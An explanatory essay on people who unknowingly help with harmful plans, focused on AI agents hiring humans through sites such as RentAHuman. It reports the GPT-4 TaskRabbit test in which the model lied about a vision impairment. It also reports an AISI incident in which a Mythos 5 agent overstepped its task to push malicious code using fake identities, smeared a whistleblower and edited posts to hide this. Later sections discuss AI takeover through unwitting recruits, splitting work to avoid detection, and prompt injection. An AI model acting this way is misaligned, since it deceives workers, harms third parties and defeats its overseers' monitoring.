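CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* states that Ukraine moved "all personnel involved in the operation" out of Russia before the launch, which is true only if the five drivers don't count as personnel. Ukraine could argue that it was attacking bombers used against its cities, and that warning the drivers would have ruined the operation. Both are strong arguments that explain why the SBU kept the men ignorant, but its plan still left them beside the trucks when the police arrived.

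### Life sentences for a shipment of plastic film

In an earlier Ukrainian operation, on 8 October 2022, a truck bomb exploded on the Kerch Bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea, and killed the driver. He, too, appears not to have known what he was carrying. According to The Insider, the people who had arranged the shipment believed it was polyethylene film for construction.

A Russian military court later sentenced eight men to life imprisonment for terrorism and transporting explosives. The Insider's *Russia sentences eight defendants in Kerch Bridge bombing case to life imprisonment* describes them as six business owners, a farmer and a long-haul truck driver. In January 2026 the men published an appeal to the presidents of Russia, Ukraine and the United States, saying they were victims of a miscarriage of justice. Maliuk had confirmed that the SBU used them without their knowledge.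 *Eight defendants in the case of the Crimean Bridge bombing*, by the Russian human-rights project Memorial, calls them political prisoners.

A forwarding agent usually sees only the paperwork for a load, not the load itself. The people responsible for inspecting the cargo had also let it into Russia. The Insider's *Unwilling "terrorists"* found that no customs or security officer had been held to account for this. It also reports that investigators had still not established what exploded, and had copied Ukraine's official statement instead of carrying out proper forensic tests.

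These men seem to have known no more than the Spiderweb drivers, and possibly less, since none of them is reported to have seen anything like a drone under a roof. Yet they got life sentences, while a senior prosecutor found the evidence against the drivers too weak for a trial. The sources don't explain the difference, but it suggests that unwitting participants cannot count on their ignorance to protect them, particularly when the real planners are out of reach and the authorities want somebody to convict.

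### Recruits who knew they were committing a crime

Since 2022, people acting for Russia have used the messaging app Telegram to recruit strangers for sabotage in Europe. Many of these recruits knew much more than the drivers did, because they were often paid to set fires, which could not be disguised as haulage.

Seth Jones of the American research institute CSIS, in *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* (2025), counted three Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. The Associated Press, using a broader definition, had listed 145 incidents by December 2025 that Western officials linked to Russia, including some cyberattacks and propaganda. Russia denies running such a campaign. Neither count shows how many recruits knew whom they were working for, so evidence of this comes mostly from individual trials.

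In March 2024 a group of men burned a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, who organised the fire, had been in contact over Telegram with people linked to Wagner, a Russian mercenary group. He pleaded guilty to an offence under Britain's National Security Act, and in October 2025 a judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison. Prosecutors charged his recruits with arson and did not have to prove that the men knew about the Russian link.

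Those men may not have known what the arson was for, but they knew they were burning down somebody's warehouse, and that was a good reason to refuse. The same is true of a Ukrainian teenager who planted a firebomb in an Ikea shop in Vilnius in May 2024. Lithuanian prosecutors said he had been promised €10,000 and a BMW. A court sentenced him to three years and four months. Hiding the client probably made these jobs easier to fill, since some people will commit arson for money but not for a foreign state at war with their own country.

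Some jobs are less obviously criminal than arson but more suspicious than delivering huts. A recruit who photographs a railway line for a stranger on Telegram may suspect that something is wrong without knowing what. He can ask only the stranger, who could lie as easily as Tymofeyev did. If he wants the money, he may also prefer not to hear the truth.

Recruits who know they are carrying a bomb can still be deceived about the danger to themselves. In March 2025 a device exploded in the Ukrainian city of Ivano-Frankivsk, killing a 17-year-old and injuring a 15-year-old. The SBU said that Russian intelligence had recruited both boys through Telegram and set off the bomb remotely while they were carrying it. The SBU is a party to the war and has an interest in deterring other recruits. If its account is right, the boys knew what they had agreed to do but not that their handler planned to kill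 them.

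## AI systems that hire people, 2023 to 2026

The saboteurs whom Russia recruited over Telegram took instructions from human strangers. Since 2023, some workers have taken jobs from AI systems instead. The first well-known case came from a safety test, and most of the later evidence comes from one website.

### The worker who asked whether his client was a robot

In 2023 OpenAI published an excerpt from a test in which an early version of its GPT-4 model hired a person through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. The worker asked whether his client was a robot, and the model said it was not. The story drew wide attention, but the excerpt left out much of what the human testers had done.

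ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* gives the full sequence of events. The testers, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, put the plan in the prompt. They told the model that it could not solve captchas, that it wanted an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee, and that its task was to hire a human to open the account. They also supplied a TaskRabbit account, a debit card with $250 on it and a false name, Mary Brown, so the worker was wrong about who his client was before the model first wrote to him.

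A researcher operated the browser, carrying out the model's typed commands and describing each page to it in text. The model itself wrote the job description, offered $20, picked a worker from the list and answered his messages. The worker opened the account in about fifteen minutes.

When the model tried to log in, the site presented another captcha. The model wrote that it could delegate this to another copy of itself, but a copy would have been no better at reading images. The researcher replaced that step with a hint that the worker knew how to solve captchas. The model then sent the worker a screenshot of the captcha, and he solved it. When the site presented a second one, the worker asked his question, with a laughing emoji.

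The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker, "I have a vision impairment." He solved the second captcha too, but it expired before the model submitted the answer, and the researcher stopped there.

The testers had set up the false name and the hiring, but nobody had told the model to invent a disability. Like the truck driver who telephoned Tymofeyev about the drones, the worker noticed something odd, asked his employer and got a plausible explanation. But he already knew what he was being paid to do, and might have carried on if the model had told him the truth.

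The test is now out of date. Vice noted at the time that the testers had used a different version of the model from the one OpenAI released, and later models can read images and operate a browser without a researcher typing for them.

### Who wanted the person hired

A person may decide on a job and use an agent only to advertise it and handle the replies. The worker then has a human client who knows what the job is for, and the software does roughly what a secretary would do.

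An agent can also hire people while staying within its instructions. Somebody gives it a goal and a budget, and it works out that it needs a person to visit a shop or photograph a street. General Groves knew what the women at Oak Ridge were helping to build, and Tymofeyev knew what was in the cabins, but when an agent does the hiring, the person who knows the purpose of the work may not know that the worker exists.

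An agent might also hire people for something nobody asked it to do, perhaps because it found a forbidden shortcut to its goal. The account's owner could then know as little as the worker about what the work is for.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish whoever gives an agent its authority from the people its actions affect. They argue that the people affected need their own ways to find out what is happening, object to it and get a remedy. A hired worker may need all of these while also carrying out the action.

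### How RentAHuman works

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can find, hire and pay people. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and Patricia Tani launched it on 1 February 2026. It took a day and a half to build, according to Becher (2026) in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*.

A developer can connect an agent to the site through an API (a set of commands that lets one program use another) or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The agent can then search people's profiles by location, skill and hourly rate. It can message one person or post a task, which the site calls a bounty, and choose from the people who apply.

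The platform holds the payment while the worker does the job. The worker uploads proof, typically a photograph that records the time or place, and the agent compares it with the instructions. If the agent approves the work, the platform releases the money.

People can also post tasks. In December 2026 RentAHuman suggested on its home page sending someone to inspect a storefront, collect a package or document an event. Scammers had sent Lo-Letha Hall to collect a package, and a worker who took a similar job might know as little as she did about why someone wanted the package.

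For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 tasks that were publicly visible on the site on 20 February 2026. Each had a description, a price and a display name that the requester could change. The requester-type field in the site's records read "human" for 300 of the tasks, including every one that had arrived through the API or MCP. Workers had no reliable way to find out whether a person or a program had posted a task.

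Even an accurate label would not have identified the client. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an AI agent has no legal identity, so the contract must be with someone else, such as the agent's developer, the account owner or the platform.

### Many profiles and few jobs

RentAHuman had 130 applicants on its first morning and more than 145,000 within days. Becher reported that it had more than 590,000 registered workers by 11 March. In early December, RentAHuman claimed more than 787,000 profiles on its home page, so most of the growth came in the first six weeks.

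The amount of work is much harder to establish. Becher also reported 11,300 open tasks in March, or about one for every 50 workers. But the site may have been counting places for workers as tasks. On the day Mehta and Deshkumar found 303 tasks, the home page gave a total of 12,049, which was exactly the number of workers those 303 tasks had room for. A single task could pay up to 500 people to follow the same social-media account.

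Requesters had filled very few of those places. Mehta and Deshkumar report 295 filled places in one passage, which would be 2.4%, and an overall rate of 0.8% in another. Of the 37 tasks marked "completed", 35 had no worker on record. The researchers suspect that some requesters collect the work and never pay. One researcher applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as instructed and sent a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application. A single attempt can't show how common this is, and some requesters may mark a task as completed just to close it.

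Tani told reporters that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs by March, or about one for every 107 people registered. This is the company's own count, and it may include direct bookings that would not appear in a public list of tasks.

The founders' revenue figure is also a poor measure of hiring. *RentAHuman*, a page by the start-up investor Y Combinator, repeats Liteplo's claim that the site had $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. The site sold verified accounts for $9.99 a month, so about 2,000 subscribers could have produced that sum without an agent hiring anybody. In December the home page showed the number of profiles, the number of countries and the number of publications that had featured the site, but not the number of jobs done.

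Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, looked for work on RentAHuman soon after its launch. Ars Technica reprinted his article as *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). He asked for $20 an hour and then $5, but no agent contacted him. He also applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it, and heard nothing.

Rogers did get a job delivering flowers to the AI company Anthropic for $110. Wilkins's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* reports that he stopped replying when he discovered that the job was a publicity stunt for an AI start-up. The agent sent him ten follow-up messages, some only half an hour apart, and then wrote to his work email address. For his last job, he was supposed to put up flyers for 50 cents each. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that he took a taxi to collect them, had to change direction when the contact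 moved the meeting point, and arrived to find that they weren't ready.

Rogers turned down the delivery partly because of what it was for. He had learned its purpose in time to refuse, and he had a salary to rely on. His two days are reasonable evidence that a new site had little work to offer, but we can't infer much from them about what AI agents can do, because the technology has changed so quickly.

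### What the 303 tasks asked for

Mehta and Deshkumar each classified all the tasks separately and then settled their disagreements. They identified six kinds of abuse.

| Kind of abuse | Tasks | Example | Median pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | Open new email and phone accounts for the requester | $13 |
| Impersonation | 4 | Attend job interviews and daily meetings as somebody else | $60 an hour |
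| Reconnaissance and checking | 12 | Take photographs of a glacier with location data | $10 |
| Social-media manipulation | 5 | Follow an account | $1 |
| Help with login codes | 1 | Assist with a one-time security code | $60 |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through the requester's link | $4 |

These add up to 35, or about 12% of the tasks. In a later test of content filters, the researchers count 51 abusive tasks, or 17%, and don't explain the difference.

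Some of the labels also seem harsh, since the tasks could have been innocent. Seven tasks in the reconnaissance group came from one automated system, which asked people to phone a public library and confirm details such as its opening hours. Another requester wanted someone to meet a man outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink.

Workers are least able to spot a bad purpose in tasks like these, however. Anyone who took the impersonation job, which asked for "discretion and confidentiality at all times", would have known that they were deceiving an employer. But a caller who asks about opening hours would read out the same question whether the answer was for a guidebook or a burglar. Another requester wanted someone to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them face to face. A worker might have guessed that the requester was an old friend, a debt collector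 or a stalker.

Some people applied even when the job was plainly suspicious. The request for help with a security code received 79 applications, and one of the tasks to open email accounts received 87. The applicants may not all have been willing to do the work, and some may not have understood what the accounts were for. Still, the response is consistent with the experiment in which about three-quarters of workers logged in to a stranger's email.

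Simple screening would have caught many of the crude cases. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules, including one that flagged tasks that moved the conversation to services such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Together the rules flagged 52 of 303 tasks, with one false alarm. But the researchers wrote the rules after classifying those same tasks, so the rules might work less well on new ones, and a careful requester could evade them by rewording the advertisement.

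### Why an automated post may be a person's idea

Of the 303 tasks, 99 (32.7%) came through what the study calls programmatic channels, with 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The other 204 came through the ordinary website.

This does not mean that an AI system chose a third of the jobs. The study can tell which route a task took because the site assigns each requester an identifier based on how they connect. But a person can write a short script that posts jobs through the API with no AI involved, or use MCP to ask a chatbot to advertise for a dog walker, then correct the wording and approve the post. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge both possibilities.

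They found several further signs of automation. One account posted 20 tasks, with a median gap of 28 seconds. Many titles were nearly identical. Some posts included instructions to send results to a web address that means "this computer", which works only for a program on the requester's own machine. A person who had read such a post carefully would probably have noticed that no worker could use the address.

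These are good reasons to think software posted the tasks, but a script written by a person would leave the same traces, so they don't show who decided on the job. The display names don't show this either, since one account appeared as "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor".

The researchers describe 32.7% as a lower bound because an agent can also use the website through a browser and look like a human customer. The bound applies only to automated posting, so the number of jobs that an AI system chose could be more than 99 or close to none.

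An account named "Cursor Agent" may have been an agent hiring within broad instructions. It posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a code editor. The researchers suggest that such an assistant could hire people without the developer realising, but they could not rule out that a person was directing the account.

They also describe a danger they did not observe. An outsider could get an agent to post a job by hiding instructions in text the agent reads, a trick known as prompt injection. The worker would then carry out the outsider's plan at the account owner's expense.

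### Workers who knew an AI had hired them

In March 2026 an AI agent called Lobsty Klawfman hired Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez, a content creator in Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, to release a lobster into the sea. In an exchange reported in Wilkins's *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human*, the agent's anonymous operators said that it had come up with the idea, emailed many of about 70 candidates and chosen Alvarez. If that is true, the agent was hiring within its instructions.

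The operators stepped in a few times to make sure that whoever got the job would look after the lobster. They also described photographs and video to the agent, which could not see them. When they reported that a clip did not show the moment of release, the agent scolded Alvarez in public.

Alvarez knew that he was working for an AI agent. In his farewell post he told the lobster that "another lobster paid for your ransom". A man hired to hold a sign at a busy crossing in Tokyo also knew, since the sign said that an AI had hired him to hold it. These jobs publicized the idea of AI hiring people, so there was no point in hiding the AI.

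Publicly reported cases are weak evidence of what other workers know. Someone who uses an agent to arrange an ordinary errand has no reason to announce it, and a worker who doesn't know that the client is a program can't tell a reporter that it is.

Alvarez complained that he had worked for two days without pay, and knowing about the agent did not settle who owed him the money. The agent wrote that the platform had released $270, while its operators said they had sent the payment but that something might have gone wrong on the site.

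### The fake accounts that pressed a software maintainer

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get a stranger to help with an attack, though it did not hire anyone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, tried to solve its challenge by inserting malicious code into a real open-source project.

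The agent researched the people who ran the project, submitted its code and created several false identities to press for approval from the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the code would install malware. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent then used a second account to discredit him. It also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

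If the agent had succeeded, the maintainer would have unwittingly helped attack the project's own users. AISI had given the agent the goal of solving the challenge, but nobody had told it to deceive people or attack a real project. Similarly, the model that lied on TaskRabbit came up with the lie itself while pursuing a result its testers had asked for.

The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking and not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had what they needed to solve it. AISI found 19 such actions in ten of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol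 took the other two.

In August AISI could not say how far the agent had understood that the maintainer was real, because the evidence was mixed. It also could not say how likely such behaviour was outside tests, because it had seen only a few cases under very specific conditions. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examined why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack and drew broader lessons.

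Demir could check the code because the project was public. He had no payment to lose by objecting, and he could warn the maintainer directly. When an agent hires a worker by private message, no outsider can do the same.

The agent's unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI, which was running the agent, discovered them only on 28 July, after its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

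## Whether people could notice an AI-directed plan

The agent in AISI's test tried to get one stranger to approve one piece of code. Several writers have argued that a far more capable AI could get people to unknowingly help with something much worse. In an interview about his book *Superintelligence* (*Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Oxford University Press), the philosopher Nick Bostrom said that an AI that could not act on physical things directly might still "manipulate humans to do its bidding", or get them to supply what it needs to build its own technology.

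Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and writes about the dangers of advanced AI, often uses a more specific example. An AI with internet access bribes or persuades someone to do a step of laboratory work, and the person doesn't know the client is an AI. Yudkowsky assumes the result would let the AI build whatever it needed next, so it might never have to hire anyone again.

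Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a slower plan in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He argued that AI systems no cleverer than skilled people could still be dangerous because there could be so many of them. He assumed that training the first such system would take 10^30 calculations and that running one copy would take 10^14 per second. The computing power used for training could then run roughly 300 million copies for a year. These copies could recruit people to rent property and servers, and could work with "(unwitting, or allied) humans" to make robots that the AIs could later take over.

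Yudkowsky's plan might need a single helper for an afternoon, while Karnofsky's would need many people over months or years. Somebody would therefore be much more likely to notice Karnofsky's.

### Five premises

None of the three writers sets out the argument formally, but each version needs something like the following premises:

1. An AI system is pursuing an aim that people would try to stop if they knew about it.
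2. The AI needs people for some of the steps.
3. It can find people and pay or persuade them to take those steps.
4. These people cannot tell from their own steps what the plan is for.
5. Nobody else puts the steps together in time to stop the plan.

Karnofsky assumed the harmful aim for the sake of argument and left the reasons for it to later essays. There is some evidence that AI agents do harmful things nobody asked for, including the attack on the open-source project. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes another case, in which an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba began mining cryptocurrency during its training although its task did not require it. Neither case is close to a plan against humanity. A harmful aim could also come from a person, and Krook considers both users who ask an agent to commit a crime and agents that break the law while pursuing a lawful goal.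 A worker who gets one small job from the agent would see much the same thing either way.

### What an AI would need people for

An AI can do a lot of business without hiring anyone. Karnofsky points out that customers can rent a server without turning up in person, and that an AI could sign a contract digitally and pay by bank transfer. It would need people mainly for physical work, access to places, and anything that requires a legal identity. It would also depend on people it had never hired, such as crews who repair power lines and technicians who replace failed servers.

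Better robots would reduce this dependence. An AI that controlled enough of them could stop hiring people, and the argument about unwitting helpers would then matter much less. But this would also remove a possible check on the AI, because a delivery driver can become suspicious and call the police, while a robot under the AI's control would not. Somebody would also have to build the robots first, and in Karnofsky's account the factory workers might be among the unwitting helpers, because a robot with a hidden way in would look the same to them as any other.

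### Cheap workers and ordinary pretexts

AI agents can already find and pay people on RentAHuman. Mehta and Deshkumar report that the median task there paid $25 per worker, so hiring 200 workers at that rate would cost $5,000. More than a third of the tasks paid less than $10. The median task received 29 applications, although requesters filled few of the places.

Criminals have usually had to recruit helpers through personal contacts, encrypted messages or hidden forums. Mehta and Deshkumar argue that a public site with automated hiring and payment makes recruitment much easier. They also found that people could do about 92% of the tasks remotely. The site was therefore stronger evidence that software can hire people for online work than that it can organise a team to work in person.

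The work can also look ordinary. Truck drivers, transcribers and image labellers already work for clients they can't identify, and a vague job from a stranger is unlikely to surprise them. Some of Karnofsky's examples don't require task fragmentation. People renting many servers for an AI might look like a small trading firm, and the landlord would have no reason to look further as long as they paid the rent. Because the building would officially belong to people, Karnofsky thought the authorities could also find it very hard to tell what was going on there.

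Krook argues that an agent could divide a crime into jobs that are each legal and look harmless, so a person given one job would not know about the rest. This seems right for many jobs, but it doesn't follow that every harmful plan can be divided this way. Some workers might also suspect something and decide not to ask.

An AI might not need to keep its helpers ignorant. Karnofsky mentions threats and sincere promises of good treatment as well as deception, and in the experiments with crowdworkers, many people went through with plainly dishonest jobs for a few dollars. But keeping helpers ignorant would still make the plan harder to expose, because each of them could reveal only their own part.

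### Missed deadlines and strange deliveries

Any plan that relies on hired strangers will suffer when they go on holiday, misread instructions or deliver things to the wrong door. Krook notes that the mastermind's original plan in a heist film almost always fails. Bostrom discounted evidence from films, telling Oxford University Press that writers design film plans to make a satisfying plot, and that a real superintelligence's plans "would very likely work".

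A better planner would allow for delays, but planning can't make a courier turn up on time. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made this objection more generally in a review of Bostrom's book. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, quotes his argument that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked whether the gap between an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison, since an elephant has a much bigger brain than a mouse but does not run the world.

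Part of this disagreement comes from definitions. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom lists social manipulation among an AI's possible "superpowers", a word he uses only for abilities that far exceed what the rest of civilisation can do together. An AI with that ability could presumably manage a few couriers, but defining such an ability doesn't mean anyone will build an AI that has it. Systems closer to human ability, like those Karnofsky described, would face the usual problems of managing people.

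If an AI ran many copies of itself, a separate copy could watch each worker, chase late deliveries and hire a replacement if the worker disappeared. But each replacement would be another person who might notice something suspicious.

Some steps look odd however the planner divides the work. A person may have to take delivery of an unusual machine, sign for a material that needs a licence or let a stranger into a restricted building. A person or machine also has to assemble the parts. In the watch trade that Babbage described, the finisher who assembled the watch understood more than the people who made the separate parts. An AI could give this step to a machine or to someone who knew the plan, but it would have to find a suitable machine or trust that person.

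### Why counting the helpers can mislead

It may seem obvious that a plan with hundreds of helpers couldn't stay secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, produced a formula for how quickly secrets leak. If N people know a secret and each has a small chance p of revealing it in a year, the chance that it comes out within t years is:

1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

The formula assumes that leaks are independent and that one leak exposes everything. Grimes estimated p from three real scandals. The lowest estimate, about four in a million, came from the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The highest, about 245 in a million, came from faulty forensic work at the FBI.

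Grimes concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable, but this depends heavily on which estimate of the leak rate per person is right. A conspiracy of 1,000 people would have an even chance of exposure after about three years at the highest rate, and after about 170 years at the lowest. Grimes chose low figures to avoid overstating the risk of exposure. For the surveillance programme, for example, he counted all 30,000 people at the agency, though far fewer probably knew about it, so the true leak rate was probably higher.

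Group size matters much more when the group runs to hundreds of thousands. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used the lowest leak rate and found that a secret shared by about 887,000 drug-company staff would have an even chance of coming out within 11 weeks. A secret shared by about 53,000 public-health staff would take 171 weeks to reach the same chance.

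These calculations are about people who know a secret and are trying to keep it, and unwitting helpers don't know the secret. If an AI hired 200 people and told none of them its aim, none of them could reveal the plan in Grimes's sense. But they would also have no reason to keep quiet. They might describe the job to their families or post a video of it, as Toloka's workers did. An outsider could then learn a lot about the tasks, but would still have to work out what they were for.

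### An invented job with 10,000 pieces

The chance of a warning depends on how the planner divides the work. Suppose an AI splits a harmful job into 10,000 pieces, 100 of which would reveal the job's purpose to someone who thought about them carefully. The AI hires 200 workers and gives each of them 50 pieces at random.

Each piece has a 99% chance of revealing nothing. The chance that all 50 of a worker's pieces reveal nothing is 0.99^50, or about 60%. So each worker has about a 40% chance of getting at least one revealing piece, and about 79 of the 200 will get one.

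Suppose that one in ten of those workers understands what the piece means, and that one in five of those who understand reports it. Each worker then has a 0.8% chance of making a report (40% × 10% × 20%). With 200 workers, the chance of at least one report is about 80%.

Small changes to the example make a large difference:

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| 100 revealing pieces, as above | 80% |
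| Ten revealing pieces | 18% |
| One revealing piece | 2% |
| 100 revealing pieces, but one in 20 of those who understand reports it | 33% |
| 100 revealing pieces, all given to the same two workers | 4% |
| 100 revealing pieces, with three different workers doing every piece | 99% |

If only one piece of the work is revealing, only one worker sees it, and that worker has a one-in-ten chance of understanding it and then a one-in-five chance of reporting it. Yudkowsky's example is close to this. If an AI needs just one person to do one odd thing, that person is unlikely to warn anyone. A plan like the one Karnofsky describes gives people many more chances to notice.

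In the last row, the AI hires three people for every piece. This makes it much less likely to lose work to a careless or missing worker, but it needs 600 workers instead of 200, and at least one of them will almost certainly report something.

The 4% estimate for the chance of a report when two workers get all the revealing pieces is probably too low. It assumes that someone who sees 50 revealing pieces is no more likely to understand them than someone who sees one. But Kauffman worked out what her satellite task might be for after seeing several similar pictures together.

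Nobody has measured how many workers would understand or report such a piece. The figure of one in five may be optimistic. In Harris and Srinivasan's experiment, about 90 people logged in to a stranger's email account, and only four of them, roughly one in 20, later wrote to the recipient about it. That rate gives the 33% in the table. But these people had already gone along with the job, and those who refused might have been more willing to report it.

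All these figures also assume the workers are independent, so that one person's failure to understand doesn't change the chance that anyone else will. A shared cover story would break this assumption. Suppose the story has a 90% chance of fooling everybody and a 10% chance of fooling nobody. On average, one worker in ten still understands a revealing piece, but the chance of a report falls from 80% to about 10%. Workers who can talk to one another aren't independent either, though that may help them, since one person who sees through the story can tell the others.

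A report also has to reach somebody who can use it. If the platform has no one to read complaints, the 80% chance of a report gives no protection. A worker who asks the requester about an odd task may do harm by warning the AI or its operator, as the Spiderweb driver's phone call warned the SBU.

Even a platform that reads every report would have trouble telling which jobs are harmful. If one worker in 200 wrongly thinks something is wrong with a harmless job of the same size, the chance of at least one report is about 63%, not much lower than for the harmful job. The platform could not sensibly stop every job that drew a single complaint. It would need to be able to find the job's other pieces and examine them.

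### What the platform could check

A platform such as RentAHuman can see every task an account posts, the workers who accept it, the messages they exchange and the photographs they send as proof. Unlike the workers, it can also tell how the requester connected to the site. Mehta and Deshkumar found copied posts using only the public listings, and the platform could search its private records the same way. It could also check whether tasks from several accounts concern the same building or person and, if they do, ask the requester to explain and hold the payment until someone has reviewed the answer.

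People would lose some privacy. Suppose a woman hires a stranger to collect her belongings from a violent former partner's house. She has a good reason not to explain the job to anyone, but a platform looking for suspicious visits might ask her to explain it. The platform would also have to store photographs showing where its workers had been and when, and someone who stole those records could use them to track people.

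An AI could divide its plan between several platforms, as weapons buyers divided their orders between suppliers. In the invented job, if four platforms each had 50 of the workers, each platform would have only about a 33% chance of receiving a report. The platforms could compare records through a shared screening body like the one for DNA orders, but that body would hold even more private information.

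### What payment firms could check

Banks and card companies can sometimes see payments across several platforms. If one account paid 200 strangers in 30 countries within a week, a bank could notice even though no single platform had all the tasks. The bank could ask who controlled the account and where the money came from, and freeze the account if the answers were unsatisfactory.

A bank that saw the payments wouldn't see what the workers had done, and a company running an honest international survey might make exactly the same payments. Of the 303 tasks on RentAHuman, 290 were priced in dollars or euros and 13 in a cryptocurrency. A bank may not see a cryptocurrency payment at all, and a price in dollars doesn't show how the money reached the worker.

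To learn more, the bank would need the task descriptions as well. It would then know what its customers had bought, where they had sent people and what work its other customers did for a living. Someone who lives on small online payments could also miss the rent because the bank mistakenly froze their account over a harmless job.

### What the agent's operator could check

The person or company running the agent (the operator) is in the best position to stop a plan early. It gives the agent its goal and budget, and can keep a record of everything the agent does. It could also require a person to approve each hire, or each new kind of job, before the agent contacts anyone. Such oversight would intrude relatively little on outsiders' privacy because the operator is already a party to the work, though it would still see workers' messages and photographs.

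These checks depend on the operator wanting to find out what the agent is doing. An operator who gave the agent a criminal goal won't report it, and one who uses an agent to save time may not read long logs. Karnofsky also imagines AI systems exploiting security holes to appear to be earning money for a company while working on something else. In that case, the operator's records could be false. Even AISI took three days to discover what its agents were doing.

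### What the AI developer could check

When an agent runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can keep records of its instructions and the text it produces. These records may include the plan before the agent divides it, which neither a platform nor a bank would see. The developer could use software to flag signs of a harmful plan for a person to review. Krook recounts that in November 2025 the AI company Anthropic identified Chinese hackers who had used its Claude model to attack about thirty targets. The hackers succeeded in a small number of cases, so a developer may discover a plan only after it has done some harm.

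AI models, too, have been given harmless-looking parts of harmful jobs. A developer that checks each conversation separately could therefore miss the plan for the same reason a worker would. To notice the plan, it would have to connect conversations from the same customer, and perhaps from customers who seem to be working together. Krook also describes teams of agents that divide a crime among themselves before hiring anyone. If those agents use models from different companies, no single developer will have the whole record.

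The loss of privacy could be greatest with chatbots, because people tell them about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. A search for long-running plans would mean keeping those conversations and linking them to a person, and others may then want the records. Krook cites *New York Times v. Microsoft*, a case about AI and copyright, as a precedent for courts ordering the preservation of chat logs. Preserved logs would help investigators reconstruct a crime, but they could also cover many people who had nothing to do with it.

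A developer could limit the damage by quickly deleting most records and keeping only those its software had flagged. But the sooner it deleted records, the harder it would be to recognise a plan that an agent carried out slowly. If the operator runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer has no records to search.

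## Legal and moral responsibility of those who did not know

If an AI agent's plan did serious harm, the police might find only the people who did tasks for the agent. Courts have dealt with unknowing helpers for centuries, and their rules protect many of them. But these rules were made for crimes in which a guilty person used the helper, and a crime planned by an AI may not involve a guilty person.

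### The courier with the bomb

*Participating in Crime* (2007), a report by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives a simple example. One man asks another to deliver a package without telling him that it contains a bomb. The courier delivers it, and the bomb kills the recipient. The courier is an innocent agent, and the sender is guilty of murder as if he had delivered the package himself.

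Courts need this rule because a person who helps with a crime is normally guilty only if somebody else commits it. The courier has not committed murder, since he didn't mean to hurt anyone. Without the rule, the sender could argue that he had only helped with a murder that nobody committed.

A planner can be legally responsible for harm done by someone they did not choose. *Innocent agency*, from the Australian Attorney-General's Department, describes an 1840 English case in which a mother gave her baby's nurse a vial of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse didn't use it, but the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave it to the baby. Because the mother had intended the baby to die, the law treated the boy's act as hers.

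Under the Australian version of the rule, a court can convict the planner without proof that the helper was innocent. The planner's conviction therefore doesn't clear the helper, who may still be liable depending on what he knew. The women accused of killing Kim Jong-nam had a harder time defending themselves because the men who could have confirmed their story had left the country.

### A risk the worker noticed

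An innocent agent lacks the state of mind that the offence requires, but some offences, such as criminal damage, require only recklessness, not intention. In *R v G & R*, decided by Britain's highest court in 2003, two boys lit newspapers, threw them under a wheelie bin behind a shop and left, assuming the fire would go out. It spread to the shop and caused over £1 million of damage.

The judges quashed the boys' convictions. They held that a person is reckless about a result if he is aware of a risk that it will happen and it is unreasonable to take that risk in the circumstances he knows about. According to the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, they thought it neither moral nor just to convict someone for failing to notice what another person would have noticed.

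Suppose a stranger pays a man to leave a heater running overnight in an empty warehouse. The man may be reckless if he realises that the building might burn down and leaves the heater on anyway, but he isn't if the danger never occurs to him, even if most people would have seen it.

A worker who only helps with someone else's crime usually has more protection. Krook quotes an English judgment from 1950, which held that a helper must "at least know the essential matters" of the offence. A vague feeling that something is wrong with a job does not meet that standard.

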